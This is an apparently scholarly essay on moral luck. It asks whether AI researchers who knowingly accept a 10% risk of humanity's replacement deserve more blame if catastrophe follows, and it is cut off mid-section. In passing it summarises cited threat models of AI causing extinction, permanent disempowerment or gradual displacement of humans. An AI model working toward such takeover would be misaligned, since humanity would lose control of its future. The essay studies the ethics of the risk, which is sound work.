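# Moral luck and blame for helping to risk humanity's replacement by AI

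## The question and the ideas it needs

Some people who build advanced AI systems believe their work could end the human species or permanently take control of the future away from it. Whether they deserve blame for this work, and whether that blame should depend on how things turn out, is an instance of an older problem that philosophers call moral luck, in which factors beyond a person's control affect how much praise or blame the person deserves. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 two researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said publicly while still employed there that AI could kill everyone, and that one of them put the chance above 10% within a decade.

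### Ana and Ben

Suppose two worlds are alike in every detail up to a certain day. In one, Ana helps to train an AI company's most capable models. In the other, Ben does the same job. They have read the same papers, attended the same safety meetings and taken the same precautions. Each believes the work carries a 10% chance that AI replaces humanity and thinks this would be terrible, but does the work anyway. After that day, AI replaces humanity in Ana's world but never does in Ben's. Nothing either of them did, knew or wanted explains the difference.

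Did Ben do wrong? The catastrophe never happened, so if he did, the wrong must be that he exposed other people to the chance of it. Philosophers call it risk imposition when someone's action exposes others to a chance of harm they would not otherwise face. On a risk-imposition view, doing this without justification is itself wrong, whether or not harm results.

Is Ben to blame? This needs an answer of its own, because a person can do wrong and have a good excuse.

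Is Ana more to blame than Ben? She knew no more than he did and was no less careful, but she helped to bring about the worst event in human history and he did not. On an outcome-based view, how wrong an act is, or how much someone is to blame for it, depends on whether the harm occurs. Someone can combine this with a risk-imposition view and hold that Ben did wrong and deserves blame, but that Ana deserves more.

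### Wrongdoing, blame, liability and regret

Everyday talk of "responsibility" runs together several judgments that can come apart in the case of Ana and Ben.

A person does wrong by doing what they ought not to do, even if they have an excuse. To be blameworthy, or culpable, the wrong act must also have come from some fault in the person. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because someone at the factory mislabelled the vial has done wrong, but she does not deserve blame. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *Moral Luck* (1979), lists involuntary movement, physical force and ignorance of the circumstances as the standard excuses. Ana and Ben cannot plead ignorance of the danger, since they gave a numerical estimate of it.

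Blaming someone also differs from thinking that something bad has happened. As Nagel puts it, to blame someone is to judge the person, which is more than regretting that an event took place or that the person exists. So although Ana's world is enormously worse than Ben's, that does not settle how bad her conduct was.

If Ana does bear some responsibility for the catastrophe, we can still separate how many things she is responsible for from how culpable she is. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman calls these the scope and the degree of responsibility, a distinction that Dana Nelkin sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025). A murderer is responsible for a death and a would-be murderer who missed is not, so the scope differs, but Zimmerman holds that the two may be equally culpable. The dispute about Ana and Ben is over degree, since nearly everyone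 can agree that Ana is responsible for more things.

Legal liability is a matter of what a court may impose, and a person can be liable without being blameworthy, or blameworthy without being liable. Under strict liability, a person must pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Nagel grants that this "may have its legal uses" but finds it irrational as a moral position. Plenty of blameworthy conduct, meanwhile, breaks no law. If AI replaces humanity by killing everyone, nobody will be left to try Ana in court or to reproach her. She could still be blameworthy, because that means deserving blame, and a person can deserve blame even if nobody is alive to blame them.

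Regret is the easiest of the four to mistake for something else. Bernard Williams, whose 1976 paper started the modern debate together with Nagel's reply, described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander would not feel, and may want to make amends to the family. We would think less of him if he shrugged the death off, although he did nothing wrong. Nagel adds a second driver, who had neglected to have his brakes checked. He will blame himself for the death, but if no child had run out, he would have blamed himself only slightly for the neglect. If Ana survived, she would surely feel worse than Ben, but that does not yet show that she is more to blame, since even a faultless driver feels terrible.

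Luck might affect more than one of these. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* distinguishes the suggestions that luck affects what a person is morally responsible for, whether an action was justified, and how good or bad a person is overall. Someone could accept one of these and reject the others. For instance, they could consistently say that Ana is morally responsible for more than Ben, even though the two are equally bad people and their choices were equally unjustified.

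### Recklessness, negligence and the moment of judgment

Two kinds of fault involve risk, recklessness and negligence. A person is reckless if they consciously take an unjustified risk with other people's interests, and negligent if they fail to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed or guarded against.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives an example of the reckless kind. A taxi driver with a family in the back seat comes to a bridge that has begun to lift, and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. A driver who simply jumped, knowing the odds, would be reckless even if the taxi landed safely. Häggström also points out that some risks are too small to object to. He would let the driver try a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, since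 crossing any street is far more dangerous.

A person who knowingly takes a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustified. Whether it is justified depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what the act is good for, and perhaps whether the people at risk agreed to it. Ana and Ben are aware of the danger, so they are reckless unless something justifies the risk they take, such as a real prospect that their work makes a still greater danger less likely. The 10% does not by itself settle whether they are reckless, but it means any justification would have to be strong.

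A colleague who has never thought about the danger cannot be reckless, but may well be negligent. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024), a paper on civilian AI that ends up in wars, argues that people are morally responsible for what they could reasonably have foreseen, as well as for what they intended. In its example, someone who throws a rock at another person's head is not excused by refusing to recognise what will probably happen. The paper also allows that developers may reduce or even remove this responsibility by taking active steps to make the foreseeable harm less likely, so it matters that Ana and Ben took exactly the same precautions.

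A person who is reckless or negligent is already at fault before anyone knows the outcome. Philosophers and lawyers call a judgment *ex ante* if it is made from the viewpoint of someone who doesn't yet know the outcome, and *ex post* if it is made from the viewpoint of someone who does. Ana and Ben are indistinguishable ex ante, but ex post one of them took part in a catastrophe.

Nagel argues that a verdict can depend on the result without depending on the mood of whoever delivers it afterwards, so hindsight may not explain the difference. In his example, a parent has carelessly left a baby in a bath with the water running. While running upstairs, the parent already knows that this was something awful if the baby has drowned, and mere carelessness if not. Ben could likewise say on any working morning, whether or not he would be right, "If this goes wrong I will have helped to do something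 unforgivable, and if it doesn't I will have been reckless."

The outcome alone cannot show that the 10% estimate was wrong. An event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten, so both Ana's catastrophe and Ben's escape are compatible with that estimate.

### Control and the four kinds of luck

The control principle counts against any difference in blame between Ana and Ben. In Nelkin's formulation, people are open to moral assessment only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. She draws the corollary that if two people differ only in ways that neither of them could control, we should not judge one more harshly than the other. Ana and Ben are such a pair by construction, so if the corollary holds for blame, Ana is no more to blame than Ben.

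The principle is familiar from everyday life. If someone steps hard on your foot and you then find out that a third person pushed her, your urge to blame her goes away. Similarly, if two careful drivers obey every rule of the road and one of them hits a dog that runs out, few people would think worse of that driver than of the other.

Yet people seem to break the principle all the time. Nagel describes a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement. If there are pedestrians there, the driver is to blame for their deaths and will probably be charged with manslaughter. If the pavement is empty, the driver has committed a much less serious offence and will be blamed much less, though the driving was just as reckless. Nagel thought that both the principle and the judgments that conflict with it are deeply rooted, and doubted that the conflict can be resolved.

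He sorted the ways in which luck bears on moral judgment into four kinds:

- Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out. Two people forget to have their brakes checked, both sets of brakes fail, and only one of the two finds a child in the road.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations and choices a person meets. Nagel's example is a concentration camp officer who, in a Germany without Nazi rule, might never have harmed anyone.
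- Constitutive luck is luck in one's temperament and character, as with an envious man who never chose to be envious.
- Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what one does. If the state of the world before a woman's birth already fixed that she would tell a certain lie, then the lie was a matter of causal luck, and the problem becomes the familiar one about free will.

Some philosophers think that causal luck is redundant, Nelkin notes, on the ground that circumstantial and constitutive luck between them already cover it.

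Ana and Ben differ only in resultant luck. They have the same character and history, and they faced the same choice. Actual people differ in all these respects at once. A programmer who retired in 1990 may have been just as willing as Ben to risk other people's lives, but no employer ever offered them the chance. Ben was luckier than Ana, but if there is circumstantial moral luck, he was unluckier than the programmer.

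### What counts as replacement

Replacement of humanity means that AI systems take humanity's place, either because human beings die out or because they permanently lose control over the future. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define extinction as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. They define permanent disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the long-term course of civilization, with no realistic means of regaining it. People might survive this, and even live comfortably. They list a third outcome, the irreversible collapse of civilization, which may leave survivors. Collapse is a catastrophe of similar scale, but it counts as replacement only if AI systems end up in humanity's place.

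The word "permanently" matters in the definition. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) describe control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so it comes in degrees. People can lose some of it to AI far weaker than the systems in the usual takeover stories. A city whose food deliveries fail because of faulty software has lost some control, but nothing has replaced its inhabitants.

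Replacement can also happen without a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes AI systems becoming more competitive than people at one social function after another, from paid work to decision making to companionship, until humans permanently lose their influence. If replacement happened this way, there might be no single day on which Ana's world and Ben's world diverged, so the example is simpler than a real case could be.

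The word "humanity" also needs defining. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, shows that some writers use it so broadly that an AI could count as human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". On that definition, if an artificial superintelligence killed every person on Earth and survived, humanity would not be extinct. Two people may therefore agree that humanity must survive while one of them works to supplant *Homo sapiens*. In the case of Ana and Ben, "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*. They do not welcome a successor, and the people of Ana's world did not choose one.

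### A risk that many people produce together

The taxi driver at the bridge creates all the danger to the passengers, whereas the 10% risk in Ana and Ben's case comes from an enterprise that includes thousands of researchers and engineers at rival companies, the executives who set the pace, the investors who fund it and the governments that allow it. Harms from AI are already hard to trace to particular design choices, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, responsibility for them is spread across those who develop the models, build applications on them, deploy them and use them. Writers on accountability call this the problem of many hands. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) explains that the number of contributors obscures who is causally responsible for what. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that distributed responsibility in general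 is a much older problem than AI.

Separate contributions can add up to a risk that none of the contributors would have accepted. Häggström considers a company that tolerates a 2% chance that its new model destroys the world. If that risk is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the company's next model and for every competitor's. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance that humanity survives drops below one half at the thirty-fifth release.

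One person may add very little to the risk. If Ben resigned, the company would probably hire someone else, and the risk might hardly change. A researcher whose work made the models safer could even be lowering it. The example supposes that Ana's and Ben's work adds at least a little to the risk, and even a small increase can matter greatly when the stakes are this high. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 deaths on average, though he warns against relying too heavily on calculations that multiply a tiny probability by a vast loss. The same calculation would apply to Ben if his work raised the chance of human extinction by one in a million.

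## Philosophical arguments on whether the outcome changes the blame

Ana and Ben add the same amount to the risk, so only the outcome could make one of them more to blame than the other. Nagel and Williams approached this possibility differently.

### Nagel's problem

Nagel starts from Immanuel Kant, who held that a good will keeps its whole worth even if it achieves nothing. Nagel adds that Kant would presumably have said it makes no moral difference whether a bad will does any damage. By this standard Ana and Ben deserve the same blame, because they made the same choice for the same reasons.

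Nagel observes that everyday blame for negligence and attempted crime seems instead to equal the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the result. He cannot mean this literally, because a fault multiplied by zero harm is zero, and Ben would then deserve no blame at all. Nagel thinks even a drunk driver who hits nobody has something to reproach himself for. Some of the blame must therefore come from the recklessness itself, and the dispute is about whether the result adds more.

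Nagel thinks that simply giving up the control principle would be too easy. He argues that each time we notice another way in which a person lacked control, we feel our judgment of them weaken, and that we still find the principle persuasive even when we see its consequences. If the principle were just a theory built on a few clear cases, the example of the reckless drivers might refute it.

Suppose we ignore the catastrophe when we judge Ana, because she did not control whether it happened. We would then judge only her decision to do the job. But she could make that decision only because she lived at the right time and somebody offered her the work, so we have to ignore her circumstances too. Her appetite for risk came partly from her genes and upbringing. Even a bare act of will has causes that began before her birth, and Nagel credits the philosopher Joel Feinberg with the point that something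 as trivial as a coughing fit can interfere with a decision. Once we exclude everything Ana did not control, what she really does, and can fairly be judged for, seems to shrink, in Nagel's words, "to an extensionless point".

Anyone who applies the control principle to every factor beyond Ana's and Ben's control will find them equal because neither deserves any blame. Someone who holds that Ben is seriously to blame, and Ana no more so, has to exclude only the results and explain why the other factors should still count.

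Nagel also discusses people who gamble on behalf of others, a closer parallel to AI research than bad driving. The Decembrists were Russian officers who persuaded their troops to revolt against the tsar in 1825. Nagel says they would have been heroes if they had established a constitutional government, but because they failed, they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments their soldiers suffered. In such cases the outcome can determine whether people are praised or blamed. A researcher might hope to benefit in the same way if AI went on to cure most diseases. But Nagel thinks a good outcome cannot redeem every gamble, because some acts are too wrong or too risky for any result to justify. He doesn't say how much risk is too much, though a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity must be a strong candidate.

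### Gauguin and the bet on a good future

*Gauguin's lucky escape* (Lang, 2018) explains that Nagel's drivers are to blame however things turn out, and that luck affects only how much. Williams instead asked whether luck could partly exempt someone from moral criticism.

Williams's essay uses a simplified version of the painter Paul Gauguin as its example. This Gauguin cares about his family but abandons them to live as a painter, knowing that they may suffer badly and unable to know whether he has the talent. Williams claims that only success can justify the choice, because Gauguin has a basis for thinking that he was right to leave if he becomes a great painter, but not if he turns out to be a poor one. Williams also argues that no moral rule could have settled the matter when Gauguin left. A rule that excused great artists would be no use to someone who doesn't yet know if he is one, and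 a rule that excused people who were convinced of their own greatness would reward self-delusion. Williams also doubts a rule that required reasonable conviction, since it is unclear what would have made Gauguin's conviction reasonable, or whether consulting professors of art would have helped.

Williams argues that only one kind of failure would prove Gauguin wrong. If Gauguin paints for years in Tahiti and the pictures are bad, the failure is intrinsic to his project, and his choice was unjustified. If an injury on the way there stops him from ever painting again, the failure is extrinsic. His family has suffered for nothing, but he never finds out whether he was wrong to go. Ana's failure is intrinsic, because she bet that people could build a system like hers and survive, and she was wrong. If an earthquake had destroyed her company before it finished its model, her project would have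 failed without anyone learning whether it was a mistake.

A researcher who bets on a good future resembles Gauguin in some ways. Both risk a great deal on an outcome nobody can foresee, and both may find it hard to regret the choice if it succeeds. But Gauguin harms a few people close to him, whereas Ana risks the lives of everyone, including billions of people who have never heard of her company.

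Williams mentions a closer parallel in passing. A trustee who looks after money for some children may not gamble with it, even if he could freely use the same strategy with his own savings and all the winnings would certainly go to the children. If the gamble pays off, Williams says, the success will not even "start to remove" the objection. This counts against the most natural defence of Ben, that everybody stood to gain from the technology.

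If, as Ben might reply, nobody appointed him trustee of humanity, then he has even less authority over other people's lives than the trustee has over the children's money. A better reply is that a trustee may have to move money out of a failing bank, even into something risky. Ben could say this only if leaving the work undone was also dangerous, or if he at least reasonably believed it was.

Nagel argued, against Williams, that success might determine how Gauguin feels about his choice, but that those feelings need not be moral ones if success doesn't allow him to justify himself to others. Williams answered that a choice can be justified even though it wrongs somebody. Politicians sometimes make such choices, and the people they cheat or injure may properly reject the justification that the rest of us accept. So even if Ben's gamble led to a wonderful future and most people were grateful,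 Williams's reasoning would allow someone to still complain that Ben had no right to take the chance.

Lang considers six accounts of how success might justify Gauguin's decision to leave his family, and finds problems with each. One account is that a successful Gauguin no longer regrets leaving. Lang objects that he may simply have stopped caring about his family, which would not show that he was right to leave. In the most refined account, success changes Gauguin's outlook so that both his goal and the way he pursued it seem justified to him. But Lang imagines another Gauguin whose paintings come to very little, and who later decides that the attempt was worthwhile anyway. His outlook has changed too, and it would be odd if that were enough to justify his leaving.

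This difficulty is worse for a bet against human extinction. Gauguin would still be around to see that he was wrong if he failed, but nobody would be if Ana's bet ended in everyone's death. Any human who looks back on such a bet will do so from a world in which people survived it, so it would be unsurprising if the bet looked better in hindsight, and that would not justify it.

### Why Ana might only seem more to blame

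Many philosophers deny that the outcome affects how much blame someone deserves. *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck* reports that some theorists of criminal law agree, holding that people who recklessly risk an outcome are as blameworthy as people who recklessly cause it. Most of us are inclined to blame Ana more, so those who take this position have to explain why that inclination is mistaken.

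Michael Zimmerman bases his explanation on a distinction between the scope and the degree of responsibility. Hartman illustrates it in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality* with two women who drive home drunk and swerve into the kerb in exactly the same way. One, whom he calls Killer, hits a pedestrian. The other, Merely Reckless, hits nobody because nobody is there. Zimmerman holds that luck is irrelevant to how much blame a person deserves. Whether somebody was standing at the kerb was a matter of luck, so the two women deserve the same amount. Killer's responsibility is wider in scope because it includes the death, but it is no greater in degree. Zimmerman would say the same of the catastrophe in Ana's world. Ana and Ben differ only in luck, so anyone who disagrees has to reject his claim that luck is irrelevant to how much blame a person deserves.

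Other philosophers treat the outcome as evidence of how careful people were or what they intended, which we can rarely observe directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that if we knew two would-be murderers were equally determined, we would no longer want to treat them differently. Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery fit this account, since people who compare a lucky and an unlucky agent side by side tend to blame them equally.

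An outcome can be evidence of how careful a company was. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be careful, and run a 5% risk of catastrophe, or careless, and run a 20% risk. If the catastrophe happens, the observer should raise the probability that the company was careless from 50% to 80%. If it doesn't, the probability should fall only to about 46%. A catastrophe is therefore much stronger evidence of carelessness than its absence is of care. But this doesn't apply to Ana and Ben, because we already know that they took the same precautions. If we still want to blame Ana more, either we have not fully absorbed that fact or we are responding to something other than evidence.

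Perhaps we are responding to how Ana ought to feel. Even Williams's faultless lorry driver feels agent-regret, which goes beyond what a bystander would feel. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes the feeling as something like self-reproach and asks whether it makes sense for someone who was not at fault. Williams thought it did. He also proposed a test to distinguish it from a mere sense that somebody ought to pay for the damage. If the driver's unease would go away once he learned that an insurer had compensated the victim, he was not feeling agent-regret.

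Susan Wolf builds on this by describing a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for the consequences of what one does, even beyond what one is strictly responsible for. She compares it to generosity, because a generous person also gives more than justice requires. On her account, we would be right to expect Ana to feel and do much more than Ben, and to want to make amends if anyone were left to receive them. We would go wrong only if we concluded from this that she deserves more blame.

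The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two objections to Wolf's account. The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that if we agree that Ana ought to blame herself more, we have no good reason to deny that she is more to blame. Darren Domsky argues that Wolf misdescribes what we think about people who cause more harm. He says we judge them to be more blameworthy, rather than merely wishing they would blame themselves more, and that this judgment still needs an explanation. Moore's objection seems weaker, because the faultless lorry driver may appropriately feel something like self-reproach without being to blame at all. Domsky's is harder to answer, although Wolf could explain the remaining judgment by combining her account with the argument about evidence.

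Henning Jensen argues on more practical grounds that we should go easier on negligent drivers who do no harm, though he thinks they are as culpable as equally negligent drivers who do. Everyone takes some risks, and nobody could live up to the standard if we blamed every lapse as though it had killed somebody. He also thinks that punishing those who cause harm, or demanding compensation from them, helps them restore their integrity. Jensen's point about everyday risks gives Ben little help. Although people can't avoid ever driving carelessly, they can easily avoid working on something they think has a 10% chance of ending humanity.

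### The person who never got the offer

Emil has the same training as Ana and Ben and makes the same 10% estimate. He would have taken the same job without hesitating, but no AI company ever contacted him, and he spent his career writing payroll software. If luck cannot affect blame, is Emil as much to blame as Ben?

Zimmerman thinks Emil is as blameworthy as Ben, because Emil would freely have done what Ben did. He would grant that the scope of Emil's responsibility is zero, since there is nothing in particular for which Emil is to blame, but he holds that a person can be blameworthy without being to blame for anything in particular. He applies the same reasoning to character. In one example, George shoots a man who has insulted him, while Georg does not shoot his own insulter, perhaps because he is timid or because he is deaf and didn't hear the insults. If Georg would otherwise have fired,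 Zimmerman regards him as just as responsible as George. He makes an exception only for traits so essential to someone that without them he would be a different person.

If Zimmerman is right, many people who have never worked on AI are as blameworthy as Ben, but this does not reduce Ben's blame. Researchers sometimes say that if they resigned, somebody else would do the same work. That may be true, and it may affect how much difference they make, but on Zimmerman's view the willing replacement is as blameworthy as they are.

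Most people will find it hard to accept that someone can be blameworthy because of what they would freely have done in other circumstances. Tiffany (2023), in *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm*, assumes that a person can be blameworthy only if they are blameworthy *for* something. Others doubt that there is any fact about what a person would freely have done. Nathan Hanna describes Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful utopia and so never developed the strength to resist tyranny. She would have collaborated with the Nazis had she lived under them, but Hanna thinks she is less culpable than a real collaborator. Nagel also thought that we judge people for what they actually do, even though facing the test was a matter of luck.

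If Ben is more to blame than Emil, then luck in circumstances affects blame, and Moore argues that luck in results must affect it too. He reasons that if luck in results were morally irrelevant, luck in circumstances, character and causes would be irrelevant as well, but that at least one of these does affect blame. Moore would therefore rank Ana as most to blame, then Ben, then Emil.

Hartman thinks Moore's argument is hasty, because one kind of luck could differ from another in a morally relevant way. He argues instead from fairness. Many philosophers reject resultant luck because it seems unfair to blame Killer more than Merely Reckless, but accept that luck in circumstances or character can affect blame. Hartman calls this combination unstable. A completely fair morality would give everyone the same opportunity to avoid blame, whatever their upbringing or situation, and he thinks it plausible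 that this would require people to create themselves out of nothing. Since nobody can, nobody would be responsible for anything. If we reject that conclusion, we have already accepted that morality is unfair. Someone who accepts that Ben is more to blame than Emil because a recruiter happened to call Ben cannot defend Ana by saying it would be unfair to blame her for bad luck.

This doesn't prove that Ana is more to blame than Ben. Hartman argues only that fairness gives no reason to reject some kinds of moral luck while accepting others, and there might be another reason. In *Drawing a Line*, Demirtas (2025) proposes one, arguing that the results of an action cannot affect what makes a person morally responsible, whereas other kinds of luck can. The recruiter's call affected what Ben chose to do, and his temperament affected how he chose it. The catastrophe came after Ana had made her choices,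 so it could not affect them. If Demirtas is right, we may disregard luck in results without also disregarding the other kinds.

*What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters* gives another reason for treating the two kinds of luck differently. In cases of circumstantial luck, we judge a person for something other than what happened by luck. Ben got the offer by luck, but we judge him for accepting it. In cases of resultant luck, we judge the person for the very thing that happened by luck, as we would if we blamed Ana for the catastrophe.

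Anyone who holds this position consistently may have to go further than Zimmerman. In a dissertation, *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, Demirtas argues that what an AI does is at most a consequence of what people do, so no one is responsible for it. On this view, Ana would not be responsible for the catastrophe, and it would not make her more blameworthy. Demirtas adds that people may still be justly punished or owe reparations when AI causes harm.

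### Whether the harm makes the wrong worse

A defender of resultant luck can accept much of what Demirtas says about responsibility and still conclude that Ana is more to blame. Tiffany separates how responsible someone was from how wrong the act was, and takes deserved blame to be proportional to the two multiplied together:

blame ∝ wrongness × responsibility

Responsibility runs from 0, for someone with a complete excuse, to 1, for someone who is fully responsible. A juvenile offender may deserve less blame than an adult for the same crime because the juvenile is less responsible. A murderer deserves more blame than a petty thief with the same degree of self-control because murder is a more serious wrong. Tiffany argues that actual harm makes the wrong worse without making the person any more responsible. Questions about control bear most directly on responsibility, which is equal for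 Ana and Ben.

Tiffany's argument that bad luck can make an act like Ana's more wrong starts from luck in opportunity. Two people can have the same intentions, yet one may commit a much worse offence because the other never had the chance. Anyone who accepts this, in Tiffany's view, is under pressure to say the same when luck prevents the harm itself. Someone who agrees with Demirtas will resist, because luck in opportunity affects what a person decides to do and luck in harm does not. The disagreement is then about whether to judge Ana's act as running a 10% risk of ending humanity, which Ben also did, or as helping to end it, which he did not.

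If harm does add to the wrong, the formula does not specify how much. Tiffany warns against using it for exact calculations, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Measure wrongness from 0 to 100, and let Ana and Ben each have a responsibility of 0.9. If helping to end humanity scores 100 and merely risking it scores 20, Ana deserves 90 units of blame and Ben deserves 18. If the risk alone scores 95, Ben deserves 85.5. For a driver who glances at a phone, causing a death scores much higher than risking one, but for someone who knowingly takes a one-in-ten chance with every human life, the risk alone may score close to 100. So someone can accept resultant moral luck and still think that Ana is only slightly more to blame than Ben.

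### Intention, recklessness and relief

In a 2020 *New Statesman* article, Roger Crisp invented another pair like Ana and Ben. During a COVID-19 lockdown, Linda and Ulla each break the law by driving several hundred miles to visit their fathers in care homes. Neither knows she is carrying the virus. Linda infects nobody, but Ulla infects her father, and several people at the home die. Crisp argued that the two are in the same moral position because neither intended to hurt anyone. He compared Ulla to a careful driver who reverses over a neighbour's toddler, and proposed replacing blame with a benevolence that looks to the future.

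Hill (2022), in *Pandemic Rule-Breakers, Moral Luck, and Blaming the Blameworthy*, agrees that the case looks like resultant moral luck but thinks Crisp has analysed it badly. Hill argues that Linda and Ulla are worse than Considerate Carla, who stayed at home to protect others, because they knew of the danger and could have stayed at home too. They would be no worse than Carla if only intentions mattered. Ulla also differs from the careful driver, who was not at fault. Hill contrasts a surgeon in the 1700s, who infects patients because nobody yet understands infection, with one in 2021 who can't always be bothered to wash his hands. Both may be distressed when a patient dies, but only the modern surgeon is to blame.

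Ana and Ben are on the same side of this line as the modern surgeon. Neither intended to harm anyone, but that excuses them no more than it excuses Linda. The exchange establishes that Linda and Ulla are both at fault. Hill does not argue that Ulla deserves more blame, so the exchange leaves open whether the deaths make a difference.

Crisp also suggested that Linda and Ulla were unlucky that their fathers lived so far away, since most people never faced the temptation. Hill agrees that this may reduce their blame but sees no reason why it should remove it. Ben was also unlucky to have a skill that AI companies wanted, but he was still free to turn the job down.

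In *Moral Luck, Blameworthiness and mens rea*, Özbe (2026) rejects the usual assumption that outcome luck must matter either in every kind of case or in none. On this view, it would matter whether Ben had wanted the catastrophe. If two drivers text at the wheel and only one hits a pedestrian, the other deserves less blame because she neither intended harm nor caused any. By texting, both took a "moral risk" of becoming more blameworthy. An assassin who misses deserves no such reduction in blame, and he isn't even lucky in the everyday sense, since he wanted to hit his target. Özbe proposes that good luck reduces blame most in cases of negligence, less in cases of recklessness, and not at all when someone directly intends the harm.

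If nothing justifies his work, Ben is reckless, which puts him between people who are negligent and people who intend harm. He doesn't want AI to replace humanity, and he would be relieved to learn that it never will. On Özbe's view, his good luck would therefore reduce his blame somewhat. Good luck would reduce blame more for a colleague who negligently never thought about the danger. It would not reduce blame at all for someone who, like the assassin, intended the harm but failed, such as a person whose project to have AI supplant humanity came to nothing.

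How much Ben's blame should be reduced depends on how bad his will was, which the 10% figure alone doesn't settle. He might have taken the job because he thought he could make a dangerous project safer, or he might have taken it for the money and tried not to think about the risk. In the second case, he is closer to the assassin, though he would still rather nobody died. The stakes probably also matter, since it takes a worse will to accept a 10% chance of everyone's death than a 10% chance of denting a stranger's car.

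On Özbe's scale, a researcher who works out that the danger is 10% and carries on benefits less from good luck than one who culpably never asked. This may be right, because the first researcher knowingly accepted the danger. But it has the awkward consequence that Ben, who faced the facts, has a weaker claim to leniency than a colleague who avoided them. If the colleague avoided them on purpose to keep a clear conscience, the colleague's will was probably no better than Ben's.

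### When nobody is left to blame Ana

If AI kills everyone in Ana's world, no human will be left to blame her, so the claim that the catastrophe makes her more blameworthy can seem empty. Once the outcome is known, people can blame someone for gambling with extinction only in worlds like Ben's, where humanity survives. But replacement doesn't always kill everyone, and people who survived but permanently lost control of the future could go on blaming Ana for generations.

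Philosophers who think that Ana and Ben are equally to blame have as much reason as those who think Ana is worse to reject the claim that nobody can deserve more blame than anyone could ever give them. Someone might use this claim against outcome-based views, arguing that Ana cannot deserve more blame than Ben because nobody can blame her after the catastrophe. But nobody will be left to blame her for her recklessness either, so the same reasoning implies that she deserves less blame than Ben, and perhaps none, because she helped to kill everyone who could have blamed her.

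A person can deserve blame even if nobody is left to blame them. Suppose two people are stranded in the Antarctic, and one murders the other for his food and then freezes to death. Nobody ever learns of it, but the murderer still deserved blame. Hill makes the point more generally in correcting Nagel, who defined moral luck by how we continue to treat people. Hill argues that we often blame people who don't deserve it and fail to blame people who do, so what matters is whether the person is blameworthy.

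Nagel's account also doesn't require anyone to survive to judge Ana, because on his view people can already say what the verdict on her will be if her work helps to end humanity. They may be wrong about that verdict, but the lack of survivors to repeat it wouldn't make them wrong.

The objection has more force against some theories of blame than others. Some philosophers think of blameworthiness as a bad mark on a person's moral record, which can exist even if nobody reads it. Tiffany also discusses T. M. Scanlon's view that to blame someone is to take their action as showing something that impairs one's relationship with them. After an extinction there are no relationships left to impair. But Ana's relationship to the people whose lives she is risking exists now, and they have good reason to mind what she is doing.

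The absence of judges does count against some reasons for the *practice* of blaming people according to results. These are reasons for treating people differently after a harm without saying that they deserve different amounts of blame. Jensen wanted those who cause harm to pay compensation because doing so restores something to them. Wolf expected them to offer more than justice requires, and Demirtas allowed that they might owe reparations. These reasons do not apply if everyone is dead, because nobody can receive any of this and Ana may not be alive to offer it.

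If blame is meant to discourage people from taking such risks, waiting for the outcome creates a further problem. Suppose that society gives 100 units of blame to people whose recklessness causes a disaster and 20 to those whose recklessness does not. If the disaster leaves survivors, someone who takes a 10% risk can expect 28 units on average, and someone who takes a 50% risk can expect 60. If the disaster would kill everyone, society can only ever give the 20 units, when the disaster doesn't happen. The average is then 18 units for the 10% risk and 10 for the 50% risk, so the person who takes the greater risk can expect less blame. An outcome-based view of what Ana deserves could still be correct, but a society that waited for the outcome would only ever blame people like Ben, and it would blame each of them less because they were lucky. To discourage the gamble, people would have to blame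 Ana and Ben before anyone knew how it would turn out.

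## Philosophical arguments on whether a risk that does no harm is a wrong

Ben deserves blame only if he did something wrong, and in his world the risk he helped create did no harm. Everyone alive when he took the job died of something else, at the age they would have reached anyway. If a wrong requires a victim, it is hard to say whom he wronged.

### If nobody ends up worse off

An outcome-based view of wrongdoing is strongest when it rests on the person-affecting principle that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. In Ben's world, the danger shortened nobody's life. Someone who holds this view can still call Ben callous and say that the police would have been right to stop him, since nobody knew at the time how things would turn out. They deny only that he wronged anybody. *Unrealized Torts* (2002) describes negligence law in similar terms, as a set of duties to take care not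 to cause injuries, with no separate duty to avoid creating risks of them. The moral counterpart would be that Ben owed other people a duty not to destroy them, and that he fulfilled it.

Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, gives an example that counts against this view. Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Adam is as well off as if she had taken a taxi, but Rowe thinks she wrongs him on several plausible accounts of what it is to wrong someone. Joel Feinberg held that one person wrongs another by violating their rights without justification or excuse, which Beth can do without hitting Adam. Others hold that she wrongs him by failing to treat him as someone to whom she owes a justification, which also doesn't require hitting him.

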